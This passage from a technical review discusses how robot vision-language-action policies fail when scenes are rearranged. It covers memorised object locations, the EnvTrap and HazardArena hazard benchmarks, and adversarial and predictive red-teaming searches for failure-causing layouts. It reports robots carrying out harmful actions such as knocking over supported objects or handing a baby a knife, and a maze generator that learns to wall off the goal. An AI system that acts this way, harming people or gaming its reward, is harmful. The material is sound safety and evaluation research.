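Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the policies had linked the old place to the scene or to the requested object. They used a familiar scene but requested a different object in it. For example, a robot that learned to pick up soup in a scene might now be told to pick up butter, which is in view but not where it stood in its own training scene. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the soup's place, so the scene determined their movement. π0 and π0-FAST went to where the butter had stood in its own training scene, and π0.5 usually did too. These three policies did respond to the instruction, but by moving to a familiar place instead of to the butter in view.

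π0.5 did use what it saw, at least partly. After the researchers moved a wine bottle, the part of the model that processes the bottle's name shifted its attention to the new position. To find out whether this affected the arm, they blocked two routes by which the instruction influences actions. One passes through the image and the other bypasses it. In a stricter count that excluded ambiguous cases, the unmodified policy reached the moved target in 29 of 200 trials. With the image route blocked, it never did. With the direct route blocked, it did so in 64 trials. The policy was therefore locating the target, but a learned link between the object's name and its old place often overrode that information.

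In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 trials even with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the object when it is in its usual place, so the ordinary LIBERO test can't reveal the conflict.

Limited reach is a poor explanation for most of these failures. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) tested robots that follow written plans on all six of its LIBERO-PRO settings. Two versions completed 457 and 464 of 600 trials, so most of the tasks were possible. Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence for moved targets because they kept the policy and the arm the same. Without retraining π0.5, they strengthened the image route and weakened the direct one. This raised the share of trials in which it reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. More than a fifth of the trials that reached the target still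 failed, some perhaps because of poor grasping at unfamiliar positions.

The evidence on depth perception is less direct. *EmbodimentSemantic* (Jaber, S N et al., 2026) asked vision-language models to list the spatial relations in images of LIBERO scenes and scored their answers from 0 to 1, penalizing missing and invented relations. The models did badly on left and right, averaging about 0.28, and somewhat worse on depth (front and behind), averaging 0.22 to 0.23. The labels followed the simulator's axes rather than the camera's view, which may explain some errors. Poor depth perception could make a robot miss a moved cup, but it wouldn't explain why the robot picks up the object in the cup's old place.

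Some behaviour that looks like blind repetition may have other causes. *FocusVLA* (2026) describes a policy that dropped an object and then went through the motion of placing it with an empty gripper. *FocusVLA* attributes this to training on near-perfect demonstrations, which don't show how to recover from a mistake. The policies also don't simply replay recorded movements, so the evidence fits memorised places better than memorised movements. When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames, success fell almost to zero. This result alone proves little, because black frames are so unlike the training images that they might disrupt any policy, but π0.5's dependence on the image route supports the same conclusion.

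### Telling the robot where things are

A written description of the scene might help a policy that has trouble finding a moved object. Jaber and colleagues tested this with scene graphs, which are lists of relations such as "bowl, left of, plate". They calculated the relations from the simulator's true positions, so errors in perception couldn't affect them, and then added the relations involving the target bowl to the instruction.

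The researchers tested versions of π0 and π0.5 that had trained on the Spatial suite, with 50 trials per task and condition. The type of edit depended on the task. Grouped by edit, the results are:

| Edit | Tasks | π0, without → with graph | π0.5, without → with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped or moved | 4 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0.5% |
| Distractors removed, bowl in drawer | 1 | 0% → 0% | 46% → 76% |
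| Distractors removed, bowl next to plate | 1 | 0% → 0% | 44% → 24% |
| Instruction changed | 2 | 1% → 1% | 54% → 58% |
| Camera changed | 2 | 90% → 92% | 0% → 0% |

The graph helped most in a task where the bowl had not moved, with a gain of 30 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain that gain, but the 20-point loss in another task is less clearly a real effect. In the four tasks with swapped or moved objects, the two policies together succeeded once in 400 trials with the graph and never without it.

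These policies may have had trouble using the descriptions, which gave directions but no distances. Neither policy had trained on instructions in this form. The extra text could also reinforce the link between an object's name and its old place that Zhang and colleagues found in π0.5. A fairer test would first train a policy with scene graphs, as Jaber and colleagues propose.

The edits may also explain some failures. Two of the four tasks swap two identical-looking bowls, only one of which is the target, so the tester has to check that the instruction still describes the right one. Running another controller on each edited task would show whether it was still solvable.

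### Rearranged rooms

There is much less evidence on rearranging whole rooms. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* illustrates one case in which an agent reached a fridge in its training apartment but failed from the same starting point after the furniture and other objects had moved. The paper gives no success rates, and one example is not enough to tell whether the agent relied on the old layout, met a harder route or failed by chance.

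In the paper's method for rearranging rooms, a language model proposes where to move an object, and a program slides the object towards that place in small steps. If the object would hit something, the program stops it at the last free position, so a chair meant to move 2 m might move only 50 cm. A tester who uses this method therefore needs to record where each object ended up, not just the requested distance.

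She also needs to separate the effect of a new layout from that of a longer route. In the example house, she could rearrange the living-room furniture so that the shortest route stays at 7 m, then rearrange it to force a detour. If the robot fails equally often in both layouts, the extra distance is probably not the problem.

Moving the target to another room requires a different success rule from moving a cup on a table. The moved cup is usually still in view, so reaching for its old place is a mistake. But if the tester moves the fridge from the kitchen to the bedroom and tells a robot in the hall to find it, the robot can't see the fridge, and looking in the kitchen first is sensible because fridges are usually there. The tester should check whether the robot then notices that the fridge is missing and searches the other rooms.

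## Rearrangements that make a routine action dangerous

A robot can find the right object, grasp it cleanly and still cause an accident because something else in the room has changed. Liu and colleagues designed EnvTrap to test for this. In their main example, a robot has to clear a desk. In the original layout, it can safely remove a certain object. In the edited layout, the same object supports a heavy one, so removing it makes the heavy one fall.

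The success rate may not reveal this failure. If the tester checks only whether the object has left the desk, the robot passes in both layouts. She also has to record the hazard rate, the share of trials in which the robot's action causes harm. In simulation, EnvTrap counts falls, spills and collisions. She still needs the success rate, because a robot that never moves has a hazard rate of zero.

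### Building the scenes

Starting from a harmless instruction, the EnvTrap program picks out the verb and the target object. It then consults a hand-written list of relations that could make the action harmful, such as one object supporting another, and generates three versions of the scene in a physics simulator:

- **Safe scene:** The layout is ordinary, and the usual action completes the task.
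- **Hazardous scene:** The program rearranges the objects so that the usual action causes harm.
- **Control scene:** The same objects stand at the same average distance from each other, but without the dangerous relation. On the desk, the heavy object stands beside the other one.

The program may move objects other than the target by up to 50 cm. More than 80% of the target has to be visible from the robot's starting position. Each set of three scenes then has to pass three checks:

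1. **Nothing happens without the robot.** The simulator runs for 30 seconds with the robot still, and the hazardous scene has to remain stable.
2. **The action causes the harm.** The program carries out the intended action in all three scenes. It has to cause harm in the hazardous scene and complete the task harmlessly in the other two.
3. **The layout is plausible.** Five volunteers judge whether the arrangement could occur in such a place, and all five have to accept it.

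These checks don't establish that the robot has a safe alternative. EnvTrap's rules require the task to remain possible, and a person clearing the desk would move the heavy object first. But a policy that has learned only to take one object away may not be able to do that. Its best option is then to stop, which EnvTrap counts as avoiding the hazard.

The finished benchmark has 143 scene templates in seven task families, with 28,600 recorded runs. Averaged over the five action policies in the study, the hazard rates in the hazardous scenes were:

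| Task family | What goes wrong | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Support | An object loses its support and falls | 88% |
| Motion path | A door or other moving part hits something | 77% |
| Obstacle | The arm hits something on its way to the target | 84% |
| Grasp speed | Fast movement shakes an object loose | 88% |
| Grasp depth | The robot drops an object after a shallow grasp | 91% |
| Heat | An object that can't withstand heat goes into a hot container | 82% |
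| Unsuitable material | A hazardous material goes into a running appliance | 74% |

The layout clearly matters in the support, motion-path and obstacle families. The effect of a rearrangement is less clear in the other four. Grasp speed and depth depend largely on how the robot moves, and the temperature of a container and the state of an appliance are supposed to stay the same across the three scenes. Including these four families doesn't change the overall result much, because the average is 83% both for the first three and for all seven.

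### How often the robots caused harm

OpenVLA, π0, RT-2 and RDT are vision-language-action models. ACT is a smaller policy that learns movements from demonstrations and has no language model. Liu and colleagues also tested two world models, Cosmos Policy and DreamZero, which both predict what will happen next and choose actions.

| System | Success in safe scenes | Hazards in hazardous scenes | Hazards in control scenes | Safe success and hazard in the same pair |
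|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.4% | 80.0% | 1.4% | 62.9% |
| π0 | 95.7% | 92.9% | 0.0% | 87.1% |
| RT-2 | 84.3% | 81.4% | 0.7% | 67.1% |
| ACT | 85.7% | 84.3% | 0.7% | 78.6% |
| RDT | 88.6% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 74.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 85.7% | 81.4% | 0.7% | 55.7% |
| DreamZero | 80.0% | 86.4% | 0.0% | 60.7% |

Every system identified the right object in every scene. In 91% to 95% of the pairs of safe and hazardous scenes, a system took the same first eight actions in both, so the rearrangement seems to have had little effect on what the robots did.

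The last column shows how often a system completed the task harmlessly in the safe scene and then caused harm in its hazardous counterpart. The figure for Cosmos Policy is surprisingly low, because its success and hazard rates imply that both events should occur in at least 67% of pairs, even if they overlap as little as possible. Liu and colleagues measured the three rates in separate trials, so chance may explain some of the difference. They give no confidence intervals for these results, and small differences between systems probably mean little.

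The pattern also appeared on physical robots. After a first round with two policies and three task families, Liu and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and RDT on one task from each of the seven families, with 140 trials per policy in each kind of scene. Hazard rates were 79% to 87% in hazardous scenes and 0% to 3% in control scenes, much as in simulation. But the policies had success rates of only 56% to 64% in safe scenes.

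These lower success rates make the accidents harder to interpret. RDT completed 56% of its tasks in the safe scenes but caused harm in 87% of the hazardous ones. Even if every run it could have completed ended in an accident, about 31 percentage points would remain unexplained. Some accidents may have happened during tasks the robot would have failed anyway, and clumsy movements may have caused others. The control scenes can't rule out clumsiness, because a clumsy robot also does less damage when nothing is precariously placed.

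People had little trouble seeing the danger. Ten volunteers each looked at 30 camera images with the accompanying instructions, half from hazardous scenes and half from safe ones, and judged whether the action would cause harm. They recognised 96.0% of the hazardous scenes and 95.3% of the safe ones, for a balanced accuracy of 95.7%. The images therefore contained enough information to foresee the harm. But the researchers asked only the volunteers, not the policies, to judge danger. The test also left out the control scenes, so a volunteer could have scored well by calling anything unusual hazardous.

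### Unable to foresee harm, or never taught to avoid it?

Liu and colleagues conclude that the systems fail to anticipate the consequences of their actions. The control scenes make it unlikely that an unfamiliar appearance caused the failures, but they don't rule out a simpler explanation. The policies may be copying movements that completed the task in training, with nothing in that training to discourage side effects. In that case, a robot could predict the fall and still carry out the movement.

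Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate poor prediction from faulty perception or execution. Behaviour alone also can't show whether the robot lacked any reason to avoid harm.

The paper is unclear about how each policy was trained. It states that the vision-language-action models in the main test were released checkpoints, meaning trained versions that their developers had published. That is hard to reconcile with other reports about Google's RT-2. *VLATest* (2024) left RT-2 out of its tests because the model wasn't publicly available, and *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reported that RT-2's developers had released neither the models nor the training code. *OpenVLA*, which introduced the model of that name, also describes the related RT-2-X as closed.

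Yet in a supplementary test, Liu and colleagues trained RT-2 on new demonstrations, so they evidently had a model they could modify. They may have had private access or used someone's reconstruction. It seems best to set the RT-2 results aside until this is clear. The main finding doesn't depend on them, since the other four action policies have an average hazard rate of 84%.

The same question applies, less strongly, to the other checkpoints. Physical Intelligence, which developed π0, describes published versions tuned for particular robots or benchmarks and warns that some may be quite sensitive to the robot's setup. *OpenVLA* treats fine-tuning (further training on examples of a new task) as a key part of using such models. It would be surprising if these checkpoints succeeded in 81% to 96% of newly built scenes without fine-tuning.

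The training is clearer in the supplementary test, where OpenVLA, π0 and RT-2 learned each task only from safe demonstrations and then faced two hazards proposed by GPT-5. They caused harm in 101 of 120 trials with the hazards, and succeeded in 76 of 120 trials in the safe layouts. This result doesn't require a failure of foresight, because a policy that had learned its demonstrations well would also repeat the usual action, which had always ended safely in training.

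Indifference to side effects probably isn't the whole explanation either. Dropping a carried object usually spoils the robot's own task too, and the five action policies still had hazard rates of 85% to 100% in the grasp-speed and grasp-depth families. But a policy that imitates demonstrations may have learned only one way to grip a bottle, in which case predicting the drop wouldn't help prevent it.

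World models did no better than the action policies, although they should offer a better test because they make predictions. They adapted to the simulator using at most 200 safe scenes. Their predictions may also have been too optimistic. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a test of robot world models, the instruction specified that the robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the video model Wan2.2 predicted a clean lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to training on mostly successful attempts.

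A correct prediction may also have no effect on the robot's behaviour. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust Imagination* that systems that predict images and actions together typically carry out a fixed number of actions before they plan again, even if the prediction no longer matches reality. A tester can tell a wrong prediction from an unused one by saving the predicted images. If they show the heavy object staying in place, the prediction was wrong. If they show it falling and the robot goes ahead, the system predicted the fall but didn't use the prediction to choose a safer action.

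### The same movement with a harmful instruction

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence about training. It changes the instruction and the object or target it names, while keeping the layout and the required movement as similar as possible. For example, handing a baby a toy becomes handing the baby a knife, which is dangerous even though the movement is the same. Like scene edits, these changes test whether a policy holds back when a familiar movement becomes dangerous, but they aren't scene edits themselves because the instruction changes.

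HazardArena has 51 risky scenarios in seven categories: food, property, chemical, privacy, fire, personal and electrical hazards. The main experiment used ten pairs of safe and unsafe tasks. Four policies learned from 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks, and their training included no unsafe instructions. As they got better at the safe tasks, they caused harm more often in the unsafe ones. By the end of training, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones.

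Chen and colleagues also record whether the robot "commits" to an unsafe task, meaning that its gripper or the object reaches a position just short of the harm. This lets them distinguish near misses from refusals when the robot doesn't complete the task. π0 committed in 61% of unsafe trials, so many of the accidents it avoided were near misses. On one electrical task, NORA caused harm slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% of trials versus 36%) but committed much more often (62% versus 46%).

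The researchers then tried to teach the policies to refuse by adding an equal number of automatically generated examples in which the robot approaches the scene of an unsafe task and returns without carrying it out. On a real arm, with 100 trials for each of five unsafe tasks, this reduced π0's hazard rate from 39.6% to 0.4%. Its success rate on safe tasks hardly changed, going from 46.0% to 47.4%. To keep the trials safe, the researchers used a soft mannequin for the baby, disconnected the power strip and kept an emergency stop within reach.

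This is strong evidence that a lack of suitable training causes many such accidents. However, the retrained policy may have learned which words and objects go with refusing, rather than how to foresee harm. In simulation, most of the remaining failures came from pairs in which the safe and unsafe tasks looked or sounded alike. EnvTrap is harder in this respect because every version of a scene has the same instruction and objects, so only the arrangement reveals the danger.

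Chen and colleagues suspect that the policies' underlying vision-language models encode knowledge of many hazards, and that training on actions suppresses or bypasses it. As a partial check, they tested whether a separate model, Qwen3-VL-32B, could identify unsafe tasks. With the image and the text, it identified every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no property hazards. With text alone, it identified 92% of the unsafe tasks, and with the image alone only 24%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the image presumably didn't show what the robot was about to do. Still, a model that identifies danger mainly from words may do badly in the desk example, where "clear the desk" sounds harmless in every layout.

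### Noticing a hazard and acting on it

Tests of vision-language models suggest that poor foresight is also a problem. Liu and colleagues asked models about 200 pairs of scenes and found that they were much better at answering questions such as whether one object supported another than at predicting what an action would do, though the paper gives no figures for this comparison. Wang et al. (2026), in *ENACT*, found that models did worse than people at questions about how household actions change a scene, and that the gap grew with the number of actions. Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *PAC Bench*, tested models on physical constraints, including scenes in which the block a robot should pick up supports another block, and reported significant gaps in the models' understanding.

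Models that do recognise a hazard often fail to act on it. Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, added hazards to simulated kitchens and used each of eleven models in two ways. One copy of the model answered questions about hazards in the scene, and another had to remove them while doing a household task. These are the results for two of the models:

| Model and input | Hazards recognised | Hazards removed |
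|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images only | 52.5% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images and written description | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, images only | 39.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, images and written description | 60.8% | 12.3% |

The written description listed the objects in view and their true states, so the difference it made shows how much the models missed in the images. Choosing the right corrective action is harder than naming a danger, so motivation alone doesn't explain the remaining gap between recognising hazards and removing them. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on only 100 examples because of the cost.

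*IS-Bench* (2025) seems to conflict with this. It found that capable agents mostly follow explicit safety goals, and that their main weakness is recognising risks on their own. The two findings are compatible if models can identify many hazards when asked but don't look for them during a task. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 62.9% of necessary precautions when prompted to reason about safety, up from 30.3%, though such prompts also made agents complete fewer tasks. In *CAPSafe* (2026), a text-based household test, abstract safety guidelines helped only proprietary models, while demonstrations of safe plans helped consistently.

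These results matter for newer robots in which a reasoning model, such as Gemini Robotics ER 2, directs the action policy. EnvTrap's action policies date from 2023 and 2024 and work without a reasoning model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions. To find out whether such a model would prevent the accident on the desk, a tester would have to run the same three scenes with the complete system and with the policy alone. If the complete system also stops in the control scene, it may be reacting to anything unusual rather than to the danger.

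## Searching for the edit that causes failure

EnvTrap's scenes come from a hand-written list of dangerous relations, so they reveal only kinds of accident that someone had already thought of. A worst-case search looks for the edit with the lowest success rate among those that stay within the tester's limit and leave the task solvable. It can find failures that nobody expected because it uses the robot's results to help choose which edit to try next.

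She can rarely try them all. If she may move three pieces of furniture in the example house, each to any of 50 places, there are 125,000 layouts. Five trials in each, at two minutes per trial, would take almost two and a half years. The available methods differ in how they pick the few layouts she does try:

| Method | What decides the next edit | What the tester needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
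| Random sampling | Chance | The robot's results | Misses rare failures |
| Local search | The most harmful edit so far | The robot's results | Can get stuck |
| Gradients through a renderer | A calculated slope | The policy's weights and a special renderer | Can't handle all-or-nothing edits |
| Learned adversary | A model trained on earlier trials | A very large number of trials | Slow to become useful |
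| Language or vision model | A reading of the last run | A picture or record of the run | May misjudge distances and directions |

### Choosing the next edit

Random sampling estimates average performance well but easily misses rare failures. If the robot fails in one layout in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 random layouts for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

A local search stays close to edits that have already done harm:

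1. Start from a solvable layout and measure the robot's success rate.
2. Generate ten layouts that each differ from it by one small change, such as a chair moved 30 cm. Replace any that exceed the limit or make the task impossible.
3. Run five trials in each, and keep the layout with the lowest success rate if it is lower than the current one.
4. Repeat from the layout that was kept.

Twenty rounds cover 200 layouts in 1,000 trials, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes per trial. The search gets stuck if no single change makes the layout harder for the robot, even though moving two chairs at once would. Restarting from several layouts helps.

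A local search that uses only success or failure has nothing to guide it when the robot succeeds in every layout tested. The tester can instead rank the layouts by a graded score, such as the time taken or the smallest gap between the robot and the furniture. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) addresses the scarcity of failures by first learning how related but less robust agents fail.

In *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) proposed using Bayesian optimisation to reduce the number of trials when each one is expensive. The method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to estimate the outcome of untried settings and the uncertainty of each estimate. The next trial uses settings for which the model predicts a bad result or its estimate is very uncertain. This tends to work best with a few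 adjustable numbers, such as a chair's position and a lamp's brightness.

As with misleading textures, a tester who has the policy's weights can calculate which change would do harm, provided that the renderer supplies derivatives. Let *x* be a scene setting, such as the colour of one patch on a cup, *I* the camera image and *W* the probability of a wrong action. Then

d*W*/d*x* = (d*W*/d*I*) × (d*I*/d*x*)

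The policy supplies the first factor of the gradient, and the renderer supplies the second. One gradient calculation can cover thousands of settings at once, so the method is well suited to textures. It can't handle a lock, because there are no intermediate states between locked and unlocked. Moving a chair is also difficult, because the move affects everything the robot sees and does afterwards, so the tester would need derivatives of the whole simulation.

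Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, synthesised images of situations that are critical for a trained agent. Such an image can suggest a weakness, but the tester still has to find a room that would produce that image.

A learned adversary uses earlier trials to predict where the robot will fail. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes one that lets testers concentrate on the situations most likely to cause failures. Other adversaries build the scenes themselves. The generator in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) can place walls, the goal and the agent in a maze of 169 cells.

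A maze generator that is rewarded whenever the agent fails may learn to wall off the goal. The tester can discard impossible mazes, or reward the generator for the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score in the same maze. That gap is zero when the goal is unreachable.

### Failures in simple mazes

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues tested agents that had to find a goal in program-generated mazes, using a first-person 3D view. Such agents had recently matched human performance on average, but the researchers suspected that there might be whole kinds of maze the agents couldn't handle. They therefore used a search to optimise the structure of the maze to make the agents fail.

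The search found mazes in which agents that performed very well on average never reached the goal. Kohli and colleagues report that random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high probability of failure, while the search found some with a probability close to 1.

The failures also persisted after the researchers removed many of the walls. Removing walls can't make a solvable maze unsolvable, and the continued failures rule out the explanation that the original was just too complicated. Testers can do the same with a cluttered room by returning objects to their original places as long as the robot keeps failing. The few changes that remain are much easier to study than the dozens the search may have made.

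Ruderman and colleagues found that the failures transferred to other agents, including some with very different architectures. A quirk of one network wouldn't explain this, so the agents may have shared a gap in their training, for instance if the usual maze generator rarely produced this kind of maze. Transfer also speeds up the search, because a tester can search with a fast agent and then try the worst mazes on a slow one. An attacker without access to the target could search with another agent in the same way.

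Searches of this kind remained uncommon for years. As late as 2025, *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) noted that few studies of attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents considered changes to the state of the environment.

### Reading the robot's path

A robot's path shows where it hesitated, squeezed past a table or went the long way round. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, published in February 2026, uses this information to rearrange simulated homes:

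1. A trained navigation agent, a version of SPOC, looks for an object. The program draws its path on a plan of the home seen from above.
2. GPT-4.1-mini examines the plan. It reports whether the agent succeeded, lists concerns such as an inefficient path or too little clearance, and suggests in general terms what to change.
3. The same model, with a different prompt, picks one movable object and specifies a shift and a rotation. A collision check limits the move.
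4. The program redraws the plan and the model picks the next move. After several moves, the new layout is finished.

In the published example, the moves narrowed the passages. This is a sensible way to use a successful run, because an agent that barely got past a table may fail if the gap shrinks. According to the paper, this gives a more realistic result than moving every object at random.

The paper presents a proof of concept and leaves comparisons with other methods to future work, so it is unknown whether this method finds failures faster. Its stated aim is to find the layout with the lowest score, but the agent doesn't run again between moves, so the program can't identify which moves lowered the score. A tester could run the agent after each move and undo the moves that didn't lower it. The method would then be a local search in which a model proposes the candidates, and random moves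 with the same number of trials would be a fair comparison.

The model can also make spatial errors, such as moving the sofa the wrong way when trying to narrow a passage. The researchers tried showing it the redrawn plan and asking whether the move had the intended effect, so that it could correct mistakes. Newer models may need fewer corrections, but this check takes little effort compared with a wasted trial.

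### Covering every branch of a task

A search guided by failures may keep finding versions of the same failure. If the robot struggles with narrow gaps, for example, the search can produce fifty scenes with narrow gaps and none that test how it handles dirty cups. In *LogicEnvGen*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead derive scenes from the task, and try to include every situation that calls for a different response.

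A language model first splits the task into independent subtasks. For each subtask, it identifies the uncertain facts that affect what the robot should do and arranges them as questions in a decision tree, such as "Is the window open?" Each path through the tree ends in a plan for one situation.

Combining the situations from all the subtasks quickly produces too many scenes. Ten subtasks with three situations each have 59,049 combinations. LogicEnvGen therefore selects a small set of scenes in which every situation occurs at least once. For the ten subtasks, that could take as few as three scenes. In an example from the paper, this reduces 12 combinations to 4.

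The system then builds each selected scene in a simulator. The language model chooses the rooms and objects and specifies relations such as "on top of" or "near". A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of rules, positions the objects so that nothing floats or overlaps. If it can't satisfy every rule, it drops less important relations first, especially those involving objects that are only there to furnish the room.

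To measure how well LogicEnvGen's scenes reveal faults, Wang and colleagues prepared 50 household tasks with four policies each, one correct and three deliberately faulty. Some of the faulty ones lacked a branch that the task required. LogicEnvGen's scenes covered 1.08 to 2.67 times as many decision paths as other generators' scenes and improved fault detection by 3.34% to 72.00%.

These policies were behaviour trees, explicit diagrams of conditions and actions, so the results apply to errors of logic. A trained policy may have the right response to an open window and still fail because it mistakes the window for a closed one. The reduced set of scenes may also omit combinations that cause failure. For example, a robot may cope with an open window or a dirty cup alone but fail when it meets both. In LIBERO-Plus, most pairs of changes did more harm together than expected from their separate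 effects.

### Edits that only look harmful

The more edits a tester tries, the more likely she is to find one that looks harmful by luck. In the local search above, she tried 200 layouts with five trials each. Imagine that the furniture makes no difference and the robot's true success rate is 90% throughout. The probability of two successes or fewer in five trials is

0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 10 × 0.9² × 0.1³ ≈ 0.0086

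At this rate, a tester who tries 200 layouts should expect about 1.7 of them to have two successes or fewer, and has an 82% chance of seeing at least one. The tester would probably report a layout that cuts the success rate from 90% to 40% or less, though no such layout exists. A local search makes the error worse because it moves to the layout that scored badly by chance and runs the next round of trials on similar layouts.

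Candidates therefore need fresh trials, and the five trials that made a layout stand out can't count towards the final result. The tester might decide in advance to run 20 new trials and confirm the layout if the robot succeeds in 12 or fewer. The tester would then confirm a harmless layout only about 0.04% of the time, and a layout with a true success rate of 40% 98% of the time. Retesting two candidates takes 40 trials, a small addition to the first 1,000. If the simulator always produces the same run from the same start, the new trials need new starting points.

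Fresh trials remove false alarms but can't recover the harmful layouts that the first round missed. If the robot's true success rate on a layout is 40%, it still succeeds in at least three of five trials about 32% of the time, and the tester drops the layout. If she can run more trials, she can loosen the first cutoff, for example by keeping layouts with three successes or fewer, and retest more candidates.

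Another check is whether failures transfer between agents. If one agent fails in a maze by chance, there is no reason to expect a second agent to fail there too, so the shared failures that Ruderman and colleagues found are unlikely to be products of selection.

### Predicting failures on real robots

Before setting up edits for a real robot, testers would like to know which ones are worth building. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predict the effect of a change without running the robot in the changed scene:

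1. An image generator edits 100 camera images from the start of ordinary trials, for example by adding a person beside the table. It makes four versions of each, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all.
2. The policy turns each edited image into a list of numbers, its internal representation. The program measures how far this lies from the representations of familiar images.
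3. Images beyond a certain distance count as anomalies. The researchers set this distance so that the share of anomalies among ordinary images matches the robot's ordinary failure rate.
4. The predicted success rate after the change is 1 minus the share of anomalies among the edited images.

For a robot that normally succeeds in 65% of trials, the cut-off would mark 35% of ordinary images as anomalies. If the same cut-off marked 90 of the 100 images with a changed table height, the predicted success rate would be 10%.

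The researchers tested two policies that controlled a real robot arm and grasped objects in about 65% of ordinary trials. They tried 12 changes: three colours of light, three colours of table surface, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height. They ran each policy at least 20 times per change, for more than 500 trials in all.

The method ranked the changes fairly well. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, it scored 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. Its predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the first policy and 19 for the second. Majumdar and colleagues consider these errors roughly what chance would produce with about 20 real trials per change. But chance alone should cause an average error of at most about 10 points. That fits the first policy, but the method probably made real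 mistakes with the second.

Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. A tester might well have expected the policy to cope with the change in height, because it had trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in varied places. The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would reduce success more than adding the person.

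The researchers repeated the predictions with real images of the changed scenes to find out how much error the image editing introduced. The ranking scores were 0.6 and 0.8, and the average errors were 20 and 21 points, no better overall than with edited images. These predictions were noisier because there were only about 20 real images per change, but poor editing still doesn't seem to be the main problem. The method measures how unfamiliar a scene is to the policy, and a policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene or fail in a familiar one.

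The method can't detect changes that don't show in the image. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an object that has become heavier but looks the same, and a locked door that looks unlocked would be another. The method might also miss EnvTrap's hazards because, although visible, they hardly affected the policies' first actions.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) instead let the policy act inside a generated video. The team further trained the video model Veo 2 on robot data so that it predicts what four cameras will show as the robot moves. The policy chooses its next movements from the predicted images, and the model generates the images that follow. After eight seconds, a person judges whether the robot has completed its task.

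The team first compared eight versions of its policy in familiar conditions, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction on a two-armed robot. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved. A tester can therefore use the simulator to choose between policies, but not to estimate the robot's actual success rate.

For edited scenes, an image generator changed the picture from the overhead camera, and another version of Veo filled in the other three views. The edits added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. Adding the unfamiliar object wasn't purely a scene edit, because the instruction also changed to name it. The team then recreated the scenes with real objects and ran five versions of the policy in them.

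For the policy that had done best in familiar scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would lower the success rate least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The real trials broadly matched these predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. However, this correlation is based on only four kinds of edit. If predictions and results were unrelated, four points would still show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 14% of the time.

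A second measure gives the size of the simulator's ranking errors. For each edit, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that edit and any other edit the simulator misordered with it. The average of these differences over all edits was 0.06. One swapped pair with real success rates 12 percentage points apart would be enough to produce this value, so any ranking errors were small.

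The generated videos also help explain failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy approached a banana, and in many other failures with unfamiliar objects it also went to the wrong object. This couldn't have been learned from a predicted success rate alone. The team also searched generated scenes for unsafe behaviour and reproduced some examples on real robots, showing that the simulator can find real hazards. A tester would also want to know how many of its warnings are false.

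Both projects compared a short list of changes that people had chosen, rather than searching many edits for the worst case. As a next step, Majumdar and colleagues suggest searching in rounds, each adding changes similar to those with the worst predicted results. A tester could use either method to screen hundreds of edits, then physically build the few with the worst predicted results. She would also need to build some randomly chosen edits to find failures that the predictions miss.

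### From the worst case to a failure rate

A tester can also use the trials from a search to estimate how often the robot will fail in ordinary use. Suppose again that the cup stands behind the bowl on 2% of days. She runs 50 trials with the cup there and sees 45 failures, then runs 50 with ordinary arrangements and sees one. The robot failed in 46% of her trials, but only because she used the difficult arrangement in half of them.

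She can correct for this by weighting each failure. If *p*(*e*) is how often arrangement *e* occurs in the home and *q*(*e*) is how often she tested it, the estimated failure rate over *N* trials is

(1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ × *p*(*e*ᵢ)/*q*(*e*ᵢ)

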